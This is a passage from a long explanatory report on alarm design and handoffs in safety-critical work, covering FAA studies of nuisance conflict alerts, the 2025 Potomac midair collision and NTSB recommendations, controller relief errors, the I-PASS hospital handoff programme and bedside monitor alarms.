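The FAA's own researchers viewed the alerts less favourably. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, collected data from five en route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. The FAA also paid researchers at Wickens's company and at New Mexico State University to analyse conflict alerts from this data. The two studies therefore probably share many recordings, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

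The facilities had logged 36,705 conflict alerts, too many to examine one by one, so the researchers concentrated on the sectors and hours with the most alerts. In the periods they chose at the en route centres, an alert went off about every three minutes. For 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings, they could listen to the radio calls from five minutes before the alert to five minutes after it. They counted any relevant message to a pilot or another controller as a response.

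| | Conflict alerts, en route | Low-altitude warnings, en route | Conflict alerts, terminal | Low-altitude warnings, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts with usable recordings | 231 | 46 | 376 | 132 |
| No response | 62% | 91% | 44% | 61% |
| No response, or a response before the alert | 87% | 97% | 81% | 87% |
| Alert ended too soon for a response to have worked | 31% | 7% | 36% | 53% |

(The last row comes from a partly different set of alerts.)

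In all, controllers did not respond to 55% of the 785 alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) uses the percentages in the second row as estimates of how many alerts are unnecessary, on the grounds that an alert was not needed if the controller did nothing and nothing went wrong. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, then the FAA's term for a case where controllers let aircraft get closer than the rules allow.

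The third row adds alerts that came after the controller had acted. Among aircraft in conflict alerts that received a response, 67% received it before the alert. Controllers responded to 38% of en route alerts, and two-thirds of that is about 25%. Adding the 62% that got no response gives 87%. These are upper estimates, because a controller who has already warned a pilot may still find it useful to learn that the aircraft are converging.

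The 45% that Wickens and colleagues found is lower because it counts only false alerts, not true alerts that were nuisances. If controllers had acted early on two-thirds of the 55% that were true, only about 18% of all alerts would have given them new information, which is not far from the 13% implied by the FAA researchers' upper estimate.

Many of the unanswered alerts involved flights that controllers had arranged for in advance, such as military exercises and training flights. These and other special flights made up 52% of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts and 85% of those in en route low-altitude warnings. Military jets in formation can set off an alert for much of their flight, even though the controller isn't meant to separate them.

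### The 20-second estimate

The last row of the table depends on an estimate of how soon a response to an alert could take effect. Earlier research found that a radio exchange about a manoeuvre lasts 10.8 seconds on average, and that an aircraft set up for landing needs 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. Allendoerfer and colleagues concluded from these figures that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to respond. If an alert ended in less than 20 seconds and no operational error followed, they counted it as a nuisance, since no response could have taken effect by then.

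En route radar updated every 12 seconds, so the rule applied there only to alerts that lasted a single update. Near airports, where radar updated every 4.8 seconds, the rule applied to alerts that lasted up to three updates.

The two figures already add up to 21 to 23 seconds, without counting the time needed to notice the alert, read the labels or choose an instruction. The real minimum is therefore probably longer, as the researchers acknowledge. The climb figure also comes from aircraft about to land, which may not behave like jets at cruising height. In 20 seconds, two jets flying straight at each other at eight miles a minute each would close by more than the required separation of five miles.

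When used to identify nuisance alerts, the rule shows only that an alert did not cause whatever made it stop. A brief alert could still have made a controller watch the two aircraft more closely for the next few minutes.

When controllers responded only after the alert, they took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about nearby traffic and 88 seconds to give an instruction. If the alert came two minutes before the predicted loss of separation, an instruction after 88 seconds would leave 32 seconds, not much more than the minimum. Allendoerfer and colleagues thought controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed.

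Alternatively, many of these instructions may have had nothing to do with the alert. A controller might turn an aircraft towards its runway as planned and happen to resolve a conflict. The researchers separately counted instructions that were clearly about the conflict, such as those where the controller said "immediately" or mentioned the other aircraft. Only three of these instructions were the first response and came after the alert, with a median delay of four seconds. Three cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with controllers acting at once when they learn something urgent from an alert.

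### Two opposite recommendations

Allendoerfer and colleagues urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. They acknowledged that their recordings did not show that these alerts had made controllers less responsive, and relied instead on studies of alarm fatigue in other fields, including hospitals. Wickens and colleagues had looked for alarm fatigue among controllers and had not found it.

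The FAA researchers also cited a finding that people do better without an automated aid if it is less than 70% reliable. That threshold can't be compared directly with the share of conflict alerts that were unnecessary, which was over 80%. The 70% is a share of all the aid's judgments, including the times when it correctly gives no alert, while the 80% is a share of alerts only. Rein and colleagues re-estimated the threshold from 12 studies at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They then assessed a related tool that looks up to 20 minutes ahead. It met the threshold if they counted all the times it correctly gave no alert, but not if they counted none of them. They could find no threshold for the share of alerts that are valid, which is what the FAA researchers had measured.

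A better argument for reducing nuisance alerts is that organisations may switch the system off. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2024), a working paper from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), collects examples. One European approach unit turned off its conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the unit's separation rules. A provider in South America silenced an alarm that sounded like a ringing telephone and would otherwise have gone off all day. Radar records of how controllers respond to alerts cannot reveal this problem, because a system that is off produces no alerts.

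Two countries in the Americas use a compromise. Controllers can dismiss an early warning to confirm that they are dealing with the conflict. If the aircraft keep converging, a second alert goes off, and nobody can suppress it until the aircraft are safely apart. The FAA researchers had recommended a similar design, which they compared to an alarm clock's snooze button.

### Beeps and spoken words

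The sound of an alert can also affect how quickly a controller understands it. Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Austria and Croatia share a control system, COOPANS, in which the same four beeps could mean a conflict, a low aircraft or an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. Kearney, Li and Lin (2016), in *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response*, compared these beeps with a version in which a computer voice said "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace" twice between two beeps. They showed 77 Irish controllers screenshots of a radar display and timed how long they took to mark the aircraft that caused the alert.

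The spoken alerts significantly shortened response times for conflicts and restricted airspace. Controllers' experience made no significant difference in either case. However, only the spoken alerts identified the problem, so three distinct tones might have worked as well. The controllers were also seeing each traffic situation for the first time. At work they would usually have been following the aircraft already, and the American recordings suggest they would often have known about the conflict. The experiment is therefore most relevant to the less common alert that surprises a controller.

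*Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), written for the FAA, recommends sounds that controllers can easily tell apart and that convey how urgent the problem is. It also points out that American systems don't let controllers indicate that they have seen a hazard and acted on it. If they did, the software could stay silent while continuing to monitor the hazard.

Making alerts louder is riskier. An FAA standard requires an alarm to be at least 10 decibels above normal room noise. But investigators once found that someone at a control facility had muffled the low-altitude alarm's speaker with paper and masking tape. Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that a louder alarm would only irritate controllers if most alerts remained unnecessary. They instead suggested three levels of alert, from slowly flashing letters to a fast, high-pitched tone for aircraft about to lose separation.

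### When silence is good judgment

The recordings give some support to the view that controllers who ignored an alert had good reason to. Controllers often acted before the alert, many of the flights had special arrangements, and no operational errors followed. But the absence of errors does not prove that the controllers made good decisions. If two aircraft pass six miles apart after an alert, the FAA researchers' method counts it as a nuisance alert, whether the controller overlooked it or checked both tracks and decided to wait.

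The sample was also too small to rule out serious errors, which are rare. Finding none in 1,573 alerts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 500. At that rate, the 36,705 alerts in the full collection would include some 70 errors. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers chose busy periods instead of a random sample. With no errors to examine, they could not compare controllers who safely ignored an alert with any who ignored one and let aircraft get too close.

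Another limitation of radar tracks is that Wickens and colleagues could see a response only if an aircraft changed its path. In the FAA recordings, among aircraft in conflict alerts that got any response, over 90% received a warning about traffic and only about a third received an instruction. If a controller warned both pilots and left them on course, the radar tracks would show no response. Voice recordings capture these warnings, but they miss conversations between controllers sitting side by side.

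Neither kind of recording shows what the controller had noticed. Ruskin's group has also analysed 370 written reports, in which controllers can explain what they knew and expected at the time. But controllers choose which events to report, so the reports cannot show how often they overlook an alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed tracking controllers' eye movements in a simulator. A controller who looked at the two aircraft unusually often before the alert was probably already aware of the problem, while one who had looked at them no more than at any others probably learned of it from the alert.

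## The January 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. A conflict alert had started in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller called the helicopter about six seconds later. The alert was correct and he responded quickly, but his response did not prevent the collision.

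*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), combines radar data with recordings from the tower and both cockpits, so it shows what each crew heard as well as what the controller said.

### The last two minutes

The tower had separate positions for controlling airplanes and helicopters. Under its procedures, different people should normally staff them until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but supervisors could combine them. The tower had kept them combined since 3:40 that afternoon, and the controller on duty at the time of the collision had been handling both since 7:28, although enough staff were on duty to separate them. Airplanes and helicopters still used different radio frequencies, so the helicopter and airplane crews could all hear the controller but could not hear each other.

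American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was approaching the airport's main runway from the south. The controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead to make room for departures, and they agreed. The approach to that runway passed over a helicopter route along the river.

Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot, who was handling the radio, reported seeing it and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. Under this arrangement, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies.

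The NTSB concluded that the instructor probably picked out the wrong airplane. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five airplanes approaching from the south. Radio interference had also removed the word "circling" from the controller's message, so the crew may have expected the jet to continue straight towards the main runway.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, then approves visual separation |
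| 109 | He turns to an airliner waiting to take off |
| 90 | He now has 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters |
| 34 | He answers a medical helicopter |
| 26 | The conflict alert goes off |
| 20 | He asks the Army crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 17 | He tells them to pass behind it, but a brief press of a microphone switch in the helicopter blocks most of the message |
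| 15 | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation |
| 12 | The controller approves |
| 7 | The conflict alert stops |
| 4 | Another airliner calls, and he starts to answer it |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, and the conflict alert starts again at about the same moment |

The two aircraft were 1.6 miles apart when the alert first went off, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026), a presentation by the head of the investigation's air traffic control group.

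In the last 120 seconds before the collision, the controller and pilots made 29 radio transmissions, which took up 72 seconds. These figures come from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy's testimony to Congress, which includes the agency's analysis of the accident. The controller said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, when he was handling about ten aircraft. He had thought of asking for a separate helicopter controller, but then a helicopter left the area.

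The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, although visual separation rules require controllers to inform the other aircraft when two are converging. He told investigators that he had meant to go back and do so, but he also expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path.

### A question in place of a warning

FAA rules call for a safety alert when a controller believes two aircraft are dangerously close. The controller says "traffic alert", the aircraft's call sign, and the position and distance of the other aircraft. If possible, the controller also advises a turn, climb or descent, ending with "immediately". A pilot can start to act on such a message before spotting the other aircraft.

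The controller instead asked, "PAT two five do you have that C-R-J in sight?" (PAT25 was the helicopter's call sign, and a CRJ is a regional jet.) The question did not include the jet's direction or distance. He then told the crew to pass behind the jet, but that would have helped only if they were watching the right airplane, and they did not receive the words "pass behind".

The question was also a poor test of whether the crew had made a mistake, because a crew watching the wrong airplane would probably answer yes too. Suppose that one crew in five is watching the wrong airplane, and that 99% of correct crews and 95% of mistaken ones say yes. A yes then lowers the chance of a mistake only from 20% to about 19%. Asking the crew to say where the jet was would have been a better test, but there was little time for that.

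The first assurance was also weak evidence. An Army instructor who was not on the flight told investigators that he had sometimes requested visual separation before he saw the other aircraft, because he might otherwise have to wait. He expected to see it 15 to 20 seconds later and assumed that other pilots did the same.

The crew did not take the controller's question as an urgent warning. Six seconds before impact, the instructor asked the pilot to move left and added, "I think that's why he's asking". The instructor apparently thought the controller was concerned that the helicopter had drifted towards the middle of the river.

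### Expectation, workload and effort

The NTSB analysis in Homendy's testimony gives several reasons why an experienced controller might ask a question at this point. The controller expected the helicopter to stay clear because its crew had said they could see the jet. Pilots at this airport used visual separation constantly, and it had worked so often that a failure would have been hard to notice, especially under a heavy workload.

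His attention was also divided. Just before the alert, he was talking to the medical helicopter, about 16 miles west of the airport, and had probably looked at the radar display to find it. He called the Army crew only after the medical helicopter replied. Six seconds was not slow compared with the results of an experiment cited in the analysis, in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events.

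Finally, asking a question took less mental effort than giving a full safety alert. For an alert, the controller would have had to work out the jet's direction and distance from the helicopter and choose a safe manoeuvre. People under pressure have less capacity for such work.

The recordings show that the controller was busy, and his interview supports the account of what he expected. The explanation that he asked a question because it was easier is an inference from general research on workload. He may simply have thought that a question was enough.

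All three failures this report distinguishes may have played a part. The controller had little time, did not know that the crew had misidentified the jet, and relied on an arrangement that had become routine. The investigation cannot show which mattered most. The Board found that the helicopter "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory" if a separate controller, with five aircraft to watch instead of 12, had been handling the helicopters.

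### The assistant and the supervisor

Two other people in the tower could have noticed the conflict. The assistant controller's duties included watching traffic and warning the controller of conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. She looked up when she heard an exclamation, after the aircraft had collided. The NTSB found that she should have prioritized watching the aircraft and left the notes until traffic eased, though it acknowledged that her workload was also high.

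The operations supervisor was listening to the controller's radio calls over a loudspeaker and looking out of the window. He saw the collision but did not remember the alert. He told investigators that the tower had been handling "one helicopter at a time", although the controller had at least four on his frequency during much of the last 13 minutes. This belief matters because the supervisor decided whether to separate the two positions.

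He had been working in the tower for more than four hours, including over two as supervisor. The Board concluded that complacency and the long period without a break had probably made him less alert. It cited a simulation in which people took longer to detect complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on the task. The controllers' union agreement limits how long controllers should work without a break but does not cover supervisors.

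### An alert that looked the same every time

The conflict alert uses three methods to detect danger. One looks for aircraft on converging straight paths, another considers manoeuvres, and the third considers how close the aircraft are. Whichever method detects a conflict, the controller hears the same sound and sees the same flashing "CA" beside both aircraft, so the controller has to work out how serious the danger is.

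These alerts were common at the airport. They can be heard in 18 of the controllers' transmissions from the half hour before the accident, although one alert can last through several transmissions. Radar recordings of the final 18 minutes show five separate alerts, about one every three and a half minutes. Controllers told investigators that alerts often went off for aircraft that were moving apart, or continued after someone had dealt with the conflict.

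The final report cites the FAA's finding that most conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. The investigators worried that such alerts could make controllers less responsive, and Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation on the controllers' performance, calls this desensitisation "a concern".

The evidence that alarm fatigue delayed this controller is weak, because he spent most of the six seconds finishing another exchange. Alarm fatigue could still have affected how he responded. A controller who hears an alert every few minutes may learn to treat it as a reason to check on the aircraft, as this one did. The supervisor's failure to remember the alert fits desensitisation better, but his long period on duty or the shock of the accident could also explain it.

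The end of the alert may also have been unhelpful. It stopped five seconds after the controller approved visual separation for the second time, while the aircraft were still converging. If he noticed, he could easily have assumed from this that the helicopter was keeping clear.

### Would a standard warning have worked?

The NTSB found that either crew "could have taken immediate action to avert the impending collision" if the controller had given a standard safety alert. Soper's more cautious statement, that an alert "may have allowed" such action, is better supported because the crews had little time left.

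The FAA researchers estimated that a response needs at least 20 seconds, so a warning that began 20 seconds before impact was barely in time. But the helicopter only had to miss the jet, not regain the normal separation distance. If the controller had needed six seconds to warn the pilot, and the pilot six more to react and bank the helicopter, eight seconds would have remained. In that time, a turn at a 20-degree bank and the helicopter's speed of 74 knots would have moved it about 350 feet sideways from its previous path, several times the width of either aircraft.

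That calculation assumes that the turn was in the right direction and that the message was received. The controller would have had to choose the direction within a second or two, and descending was dangerous for a helicopter already below 300 feet. The microphone press that blocked "pass behind" might also have blocked part of a safety alert.

A warning to the jet would have avoided the radio problem, since the jet was on the other frequency and its cockpit recorder picked up the whole "pass behind" instruction. Its collision avoidance system announced "Traffic. Traffic." about 19 seconds before impact, but the system gives no instructions for manoeuvring that close to the ground. The jet's crew saw the helicopter only about a second before the collision.

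The NTSB simulated the accident with a newer system on the jet, altered to give avoidance instructions at lower heights. The altered system cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%. The jet's crew might therefore have avoided the helicopter if someone had told them what to do, although a computer can choose a manoeuvre faster than a controller can choose and announce one.

The controller's choice may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other roughly 15,200 times, or about 390 times a month. None of these encounters ended in a collision, so a controller had a great deal of experience to support expecting the next pair to miss each other.

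However, this controller also had an active conflict alert and, by his own account, could see that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. An unnecessary warning might have forced the jet to make a second approach and delayed a few other flights, while a missed conflict could kill everyone on both aircraft. Because a collision would be so much worse, even a small chance of one justified the warning. But he described what he saw in an interview after the accident, and knowing the outcome may have made him remember the danger as clearer than it seemed at the time.

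### Probable cause and recommendations

The probable cause centres on decisions made long before that night. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed it regularly and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the danger. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. After a near collision at the same place in 2013, a group of tower staff proposed moving or removing the route, but the FAA did neither.

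The Board also named the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation and the tower team's performance under a high workload as causes. Another was the Army's failure to make sure pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew were flying above the route's maximum height without knowing it.

In a statement attached to the final report, Homendy wrote that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". Her statement goes further than the Board's formal finding, which lists errors by the crew and the tower team among the causes. But the finding does not support blaming the 67 deaths on the controller's choice of words. A better warning might have saved the people on board, but it would not have changed the route.

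The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The Board asked the FAA to make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the danger and to train controllers on the new version. An FAA manager had testified that available software could use different colours or sounds for the three detection methods. This would show controllers which method had raised the alert, but the method is only a rough guide to severity. For example, two aircraft can be close together but already moving apart.

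The Board also recommended limits on how long supervisors work without relief, and a tool to help them assess risk. Supervisors would have to record when they combine another position with the one that controls the runways, and explain why. In 2024, the Washington tower had dropped its own requirement to record the reason. A shortage of supervisors could make relief difficult. In early January 2026, the tower had three working supervisors but was authorised to have eight.

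By the time of the final report in January 2026, the FAA had closed the stretch of the helicopter route where the aircraft collided and restricted the use of runway 33 during some helicopter flights. It had cut the airport's maximum arrival rate from 36 to 30 an hour in conditions like those on the night of the collision. It had also dropped a plan to cancel its standard for radios that prevent simultaneous transmissions from blocking each other, and asked for comments on whether the standard was obsolete. But conflict alerts still looked the same regardless of severity, and supervisors still had no mandatory breaks.

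The FAA does not have to follow the Board's recommendations. In 2016, after two other midair collisions, the Board asked the FAA to train controllers in judgment and vigilance, using those accidents as case studies. The FAA gave some training in 2017, but the Board found that the training did not cover those accidents or their lessons, and in 2023 the Board closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action". None of the controllers involved in the Washington accident knew the term for the safety method that the FAA said it had taught.

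## Handoffs between controllers and between hospital shifts

Context loss is easiest to see when one person takes over a live situation from another. The aircraft on the screen or the patients on the ward are the same as a minute earlier, but the person who remembers the earlier agreements and treatments is leaving. Controllers and hospital doctors take over in this way every day, and researchers have counted the errors that follow. (A desk handover also features in Citigroup's mistaken sale of May 2022.)

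### One aircraft or a whole position

Controllers hand off an aircraft when it leaves their airspace. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes, for instance, how a tower controller passes departing flights to a colleague in a radar room. The colleague has to add one more aircraft to the traffic they are already tracking. In a position relief, by contrast, a controller takes over a colleague's position, including every aircraft in the sector and every promise the colleague has made about them.

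The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides a handoff between controllers into four steps. First, the incoming controller reads the status displays, watches the traffic and listens to the radio. The outgoing controller then gives a spoken briefing and answers questions. Next, the incoming controller states that they have taken over. Finally, the outgoing controller reviews the checklist, corrects any omissions and watches to see whether the incoming controller needs help. The two share responsibility for a complete briefing, and neither should rush.

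*En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) lists the topics that the briefing covers, including military and other special flights, aircraft cleared for takeoff but still on the ground, aircraft that now belong to the next sector but have not yet left this one, and agreements with other controllers. A controller taking over could watch the radar for several minutes without learning some of this.

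In the last step of a handoff, outgoing controllers generally watch for less than 30 seconds, according to Bailey and colleagues. EUROCONTROL's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004) advises them to stay available for a few minutes, particularly when traffic is changing quickly.

### What a briefing adds to an alert

The two jets from the earlier example are approaching a crossing point at the same height. One is flying north and will cross first, and the other is flying east. Suppose the conflict alert goes off just after a new controller has sat down.

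| Fact | Source | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The jets will lose separation in 113 seconds | Alert and radar | The controller must act soon |
| The eastbound crew have already switched to the next controller's frequency | Briefing | A call to them will get no answer |
| Military aircraft are about to use the airspace just south of the eastbound jet | Briefing | Turning that jet right could create a second conflict |
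| The northbound crew want to descend, and the controller below has agreed | Briefing | One radio call can start the descent |

A controller with only the alert and the radar would judge the danger correctly, but might reasonably tell the eastbound jet to turn right, so that it passes further behind the other. The jet would not answer, and the controller would lose time repeating the call or telephoning the next sector. A controller who has heard the briefing would judge the danger the same way, but would know to tell the northbound jet to descend instead. At 1,500 feet a minute, it would be 1,000 feet lower after 40 seconds, which is enough separation.

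### When errors happen after a relief

For decades, American studies found that more controller errors occurred in the first ten minutes on position than in any later ten-minute period. This pattern would appear even if the risk of error never changed, because many controllers are relieved after a short time, so far more of them reach their fifth minute than their ninetieth. The error counts alone therefore can't show that the handoff briefing, the obvious suspect, is to blame.

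Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, finally had the data to test this. He compared 290 errors at six en route centres in 2006 with 1,397,206 records of how long controllers spent on position. Bailey divided the errors in each ten-minute period by the number of controllers still working when it began. Dividing by minutes worked is slightly more accurate, because some controllers leave partway through a period. Counting each of them for half the period gives these rates:

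| Time on position | Errors | Minutes worked (millions) | Errors per million minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 minutes | 52 | 13.3 | 3.9 |
| 10–20 minutes | 43 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| 20–30 minutes | 50 | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| 30–60 minutes | 85 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| 60–80 minutes | 41 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 80–120 minutes | 17 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

(The other two errors came after more than two hours.)

The early peak disappears once time worked is taken into account. If the 288 errors in the table had been spread evenly over the time worked, about 53 would have fallen in the first ten minutes, and 52 did. The error rate was highest after an hour. Bailey thought this might reflect fatigue, but chance could also produce one high period out of six.

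Bailey also estimated that 14 of the 52 early errors might be connected with the relief, because the error rate fell after the first ten minutes. That estimate uses heavily rounded rates, and the unrounded rates give four or five errors. Bailey acknowledged that he could not explain a similar rise in the third period.

The study did not measure traffic load, which could still be masking an effect. Controllers more often relieve each other when traffic is fairly light, so if newcomers made an average number of errors in lighter traffic, they were doing worse than the table suggests. Other newcomers join because traffic has become too heavy for one person, which would make newcomers look worse than they are. We cannot tell from the table which bias is larger.

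Ten-minute periods could also hide a brief spike. In their earlier study of 1,965 errors from 2001 to 2004, Bailey and colleagues found 24 cases with good evidence of both a faulty relief and a controller who had misread or overlooked something on the radar. Twelve of these came in the first ten minutes, including nine in the first five. Such errors are bound to cluster early to some extent, because investigators are more likely to suspect the briefing when it has just ended.

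The official records were poor evidence about the briefings because investigators marked the briefing as a cause of 455 errors but gave usable details for only 37. Among the 39 faults recorded in these cases, 15 were incomplete briefings and 14 were failures to use information from the briefing. In the first ten minutes, there were nine cases of unused information and five of incomplete briefings. Those nine controllers had already received the relevant fact, so a longer checklist would not have helped them.

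Some briefings happen because a controller needs help rather than a break, so a colleague takes over part of the job while the first controller keeps working. These made up only 13 of the 74 cases whose written account mentioned the briefing, but they were the ones that showed time pressure. Typically, the controller or supervisor had waited too long to divide the work, much as the tower near Washington kept its two positions combined.

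### How long the picture takes to form

In *Situational Awareness Versus Time in Position* (Schwarz and Rusitovic, 2016), Fuat Rusitovic, a controller in Vienna, guesses that he needs two to fifteen minutes to get the whole picture after taking over a position, depending on the quality of the handover and the complexity of the sector. He says that no procedure can transfer the picture completely. He also says that most incidents happen five to ten minutes after a handover, but gives no figures. In the American data, the first ten minutes accounted for only 18% of errors.

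More precise measurements come from research on automated cars, whose drivers may have to take back control at short notice. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic, each lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once clips lasted about seven to 12 seconds, but their judgment of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

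That gap matters because predicting a collision requires relative speed as well as position. A controller taking over may feel that they have the picture when they know where each aircraft is but not yet where it is going. Radar screens reduce the problem by displaying each aircraft's speed, but the controller still has to combine the speeds and headings of many pairs.

Lu and colleagues' participants only watched, and the task partly tested their memory. People do have to act in driving simulators, and Lu and colleagues cite one simulator study in which drivers needed at least eight seconds' notice to match drivers who had been in control throughout at spotting a hidden pedestrian hazard. Other studies suggest that steering and speed may take 20 to 40 seconds to settle fully. These are minimum times for a road with a few cars and no history to learn. A controller also has to find out what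 the previous controller was planning, which the screen can't fully show.

### The I-PASS programme in hospitals

Hospital doctors usually have longer to act than controllers, but they take over many patients at once, often at night and without having met them. The I-PASS programme gives these handoffs a fixed order. The outgoing doctor starts with the severity of the illness (I), then gives a patient summary (P), a list of actions (A), and the situation and plans for what might go wrong (S). The incoming doctor then repeats the main points in their own words (S, for "synthesis by receiver").

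In the final step, the doctor restates the plan, which addresses the most common fault just after controllers took over. A doctor who says "yes, got it" may have misunderstood, like the helicopter crew near Washington. Restating the plan exposes some of those misunderstandings, though the doctor may still forget it three hours later.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested the I-PASS handoff programme with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals and paediatric departments in the United States and Canada. Each site measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and measured errors again in the same months of the following year. The sites started in three waves.

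| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The study covered 10,740 admissions, and preventable injuries fell by about one for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, almost the same as the 2.4 minutes they took before. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites.

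Every site adopted the programme, so the comparison is between earlier and later periods, with no control hospitals. Comparing the same months of the year removes seasonal differences, and the staggered start makes it less likely that one outside event explains the results. But if care was already improving steadily, the results would look much the same. Starmer and colleagues expected unpreventable harm to stay level, and it did. This is only weak reassurance, because there were so few cases that the true rate could have fallen by as much as a quarter.

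Errors were also hard to count reliably. Two doctors classified each incident without knowing when it had happened, but they agreed only 70% of the time before discussing their differences. Some incidents came to light through daily surveys of the trainees, who knew they were taking part in a programme to reduce errors. The trainees also got workshops, practice sessions and feedback from senior doctors who watched their handoffs, so the five-part format may not explain the improvement.

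Later studies mostly confirm that I-PASS improves handoffs, but it is less certain that patients benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2023) describes the programme's extension to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals. The study again compared results over time. Reported harm related to handoffs fell by nearly half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022).

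Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handoffs. Eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and the complications they compared did not change significantly. Blood clots and readmissions have many causes besides a poor handoff, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

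### Is a fresh person a better judge?

Someone taking over has no earlier decision to defend and may notice what a colleague has stopped seeing. In the model of position relief that Bailey and colleagues use, the incoming controller works out where the current plan will lead and may find a conflict that the outgoing controller did not mention. This is plausible, but the error database cannot show how often it happens, because a conflict that the incoming controller spots and resolves never becomes an error.

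In the experiments on machine advice, hurried people followed fewer bad recommendations when they had first given their own answer. Assessing the situation independently first probably protects against a colleague's mistaken assumption in much the same way, but this evidence is indirect because people may treat a colleague differently from a machine.

The evidence that losing information at handoffs causes errors is more direct. In most of the recorded briefing faults, the incoming controller had not received or had not used a fact, and hospital errors fell after doctors learned to pass on more information. Bailey's error rates give no sign that controllers who have just taken over do much better or much worse than those who have been working for half an hour, which may be because the two effects cancel out.

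The person taking over is most useful while the person leaving is still there. Suppose an outgoing controller overlooks 10% of conflicts and a newcomer, who knows less of the history, overlooks 20%. Replacing one with the other doubles the misses. If both look and their mistakes are unrelated, they jointly miss only 2%. If the newcomer half of the time accepts the colleague's view without checking, they miss 6%, so much of the benefit depends on the newcomer judging independently.

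The FAA procedure helps preserve that independence because incoming controllers study the traffic before they hear the briefing. But they may then trust their own impression and pay too little attention to the outgoing controller's plan. Bailey and colleagues call this the "bypass route". It could explain some of the cases in which controllers did not use what they had heard, but so could forgetting, and the records seldom show which it was. If an alert goes off in the first few minutes, the incoming controller can ask the outgoing one about the plan, provided that person is still in the room.

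## Bedside alarms in a children's hospital

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen through sensors on the skin, and sounds an alarm when a reading falls outside a preset range. It also sounds for abnormal heart rhythms and technical faults such as a loose sensor. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where researchers filmed nurses at work for two studies, doctors chose the ranges from four preset profiles based on age, and nurses needed a doctor's order to change them. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone. During the first study, the message gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse elsewhere could not tell from the phone whether a child had stopped breathing or kicked off a sensor.

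### Accurate alarms that need no action

Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the hospital, led both studies. The first, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), classed an alarm as valid if the monitor had read the child's condition correctly. A valid alarm was actionable if it led staff to treat the child or consult a colleague at the bedside, or should have. All other alarms were nonactionable (nuisance alerts).

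| Alarm | Valid, general ward | Actionable, general ward | Valid, intensive care | Actionable, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen | 24% | 1.9% | 83% | 39% |
| Heart rate | 87% | 0% | 95% | 1% |
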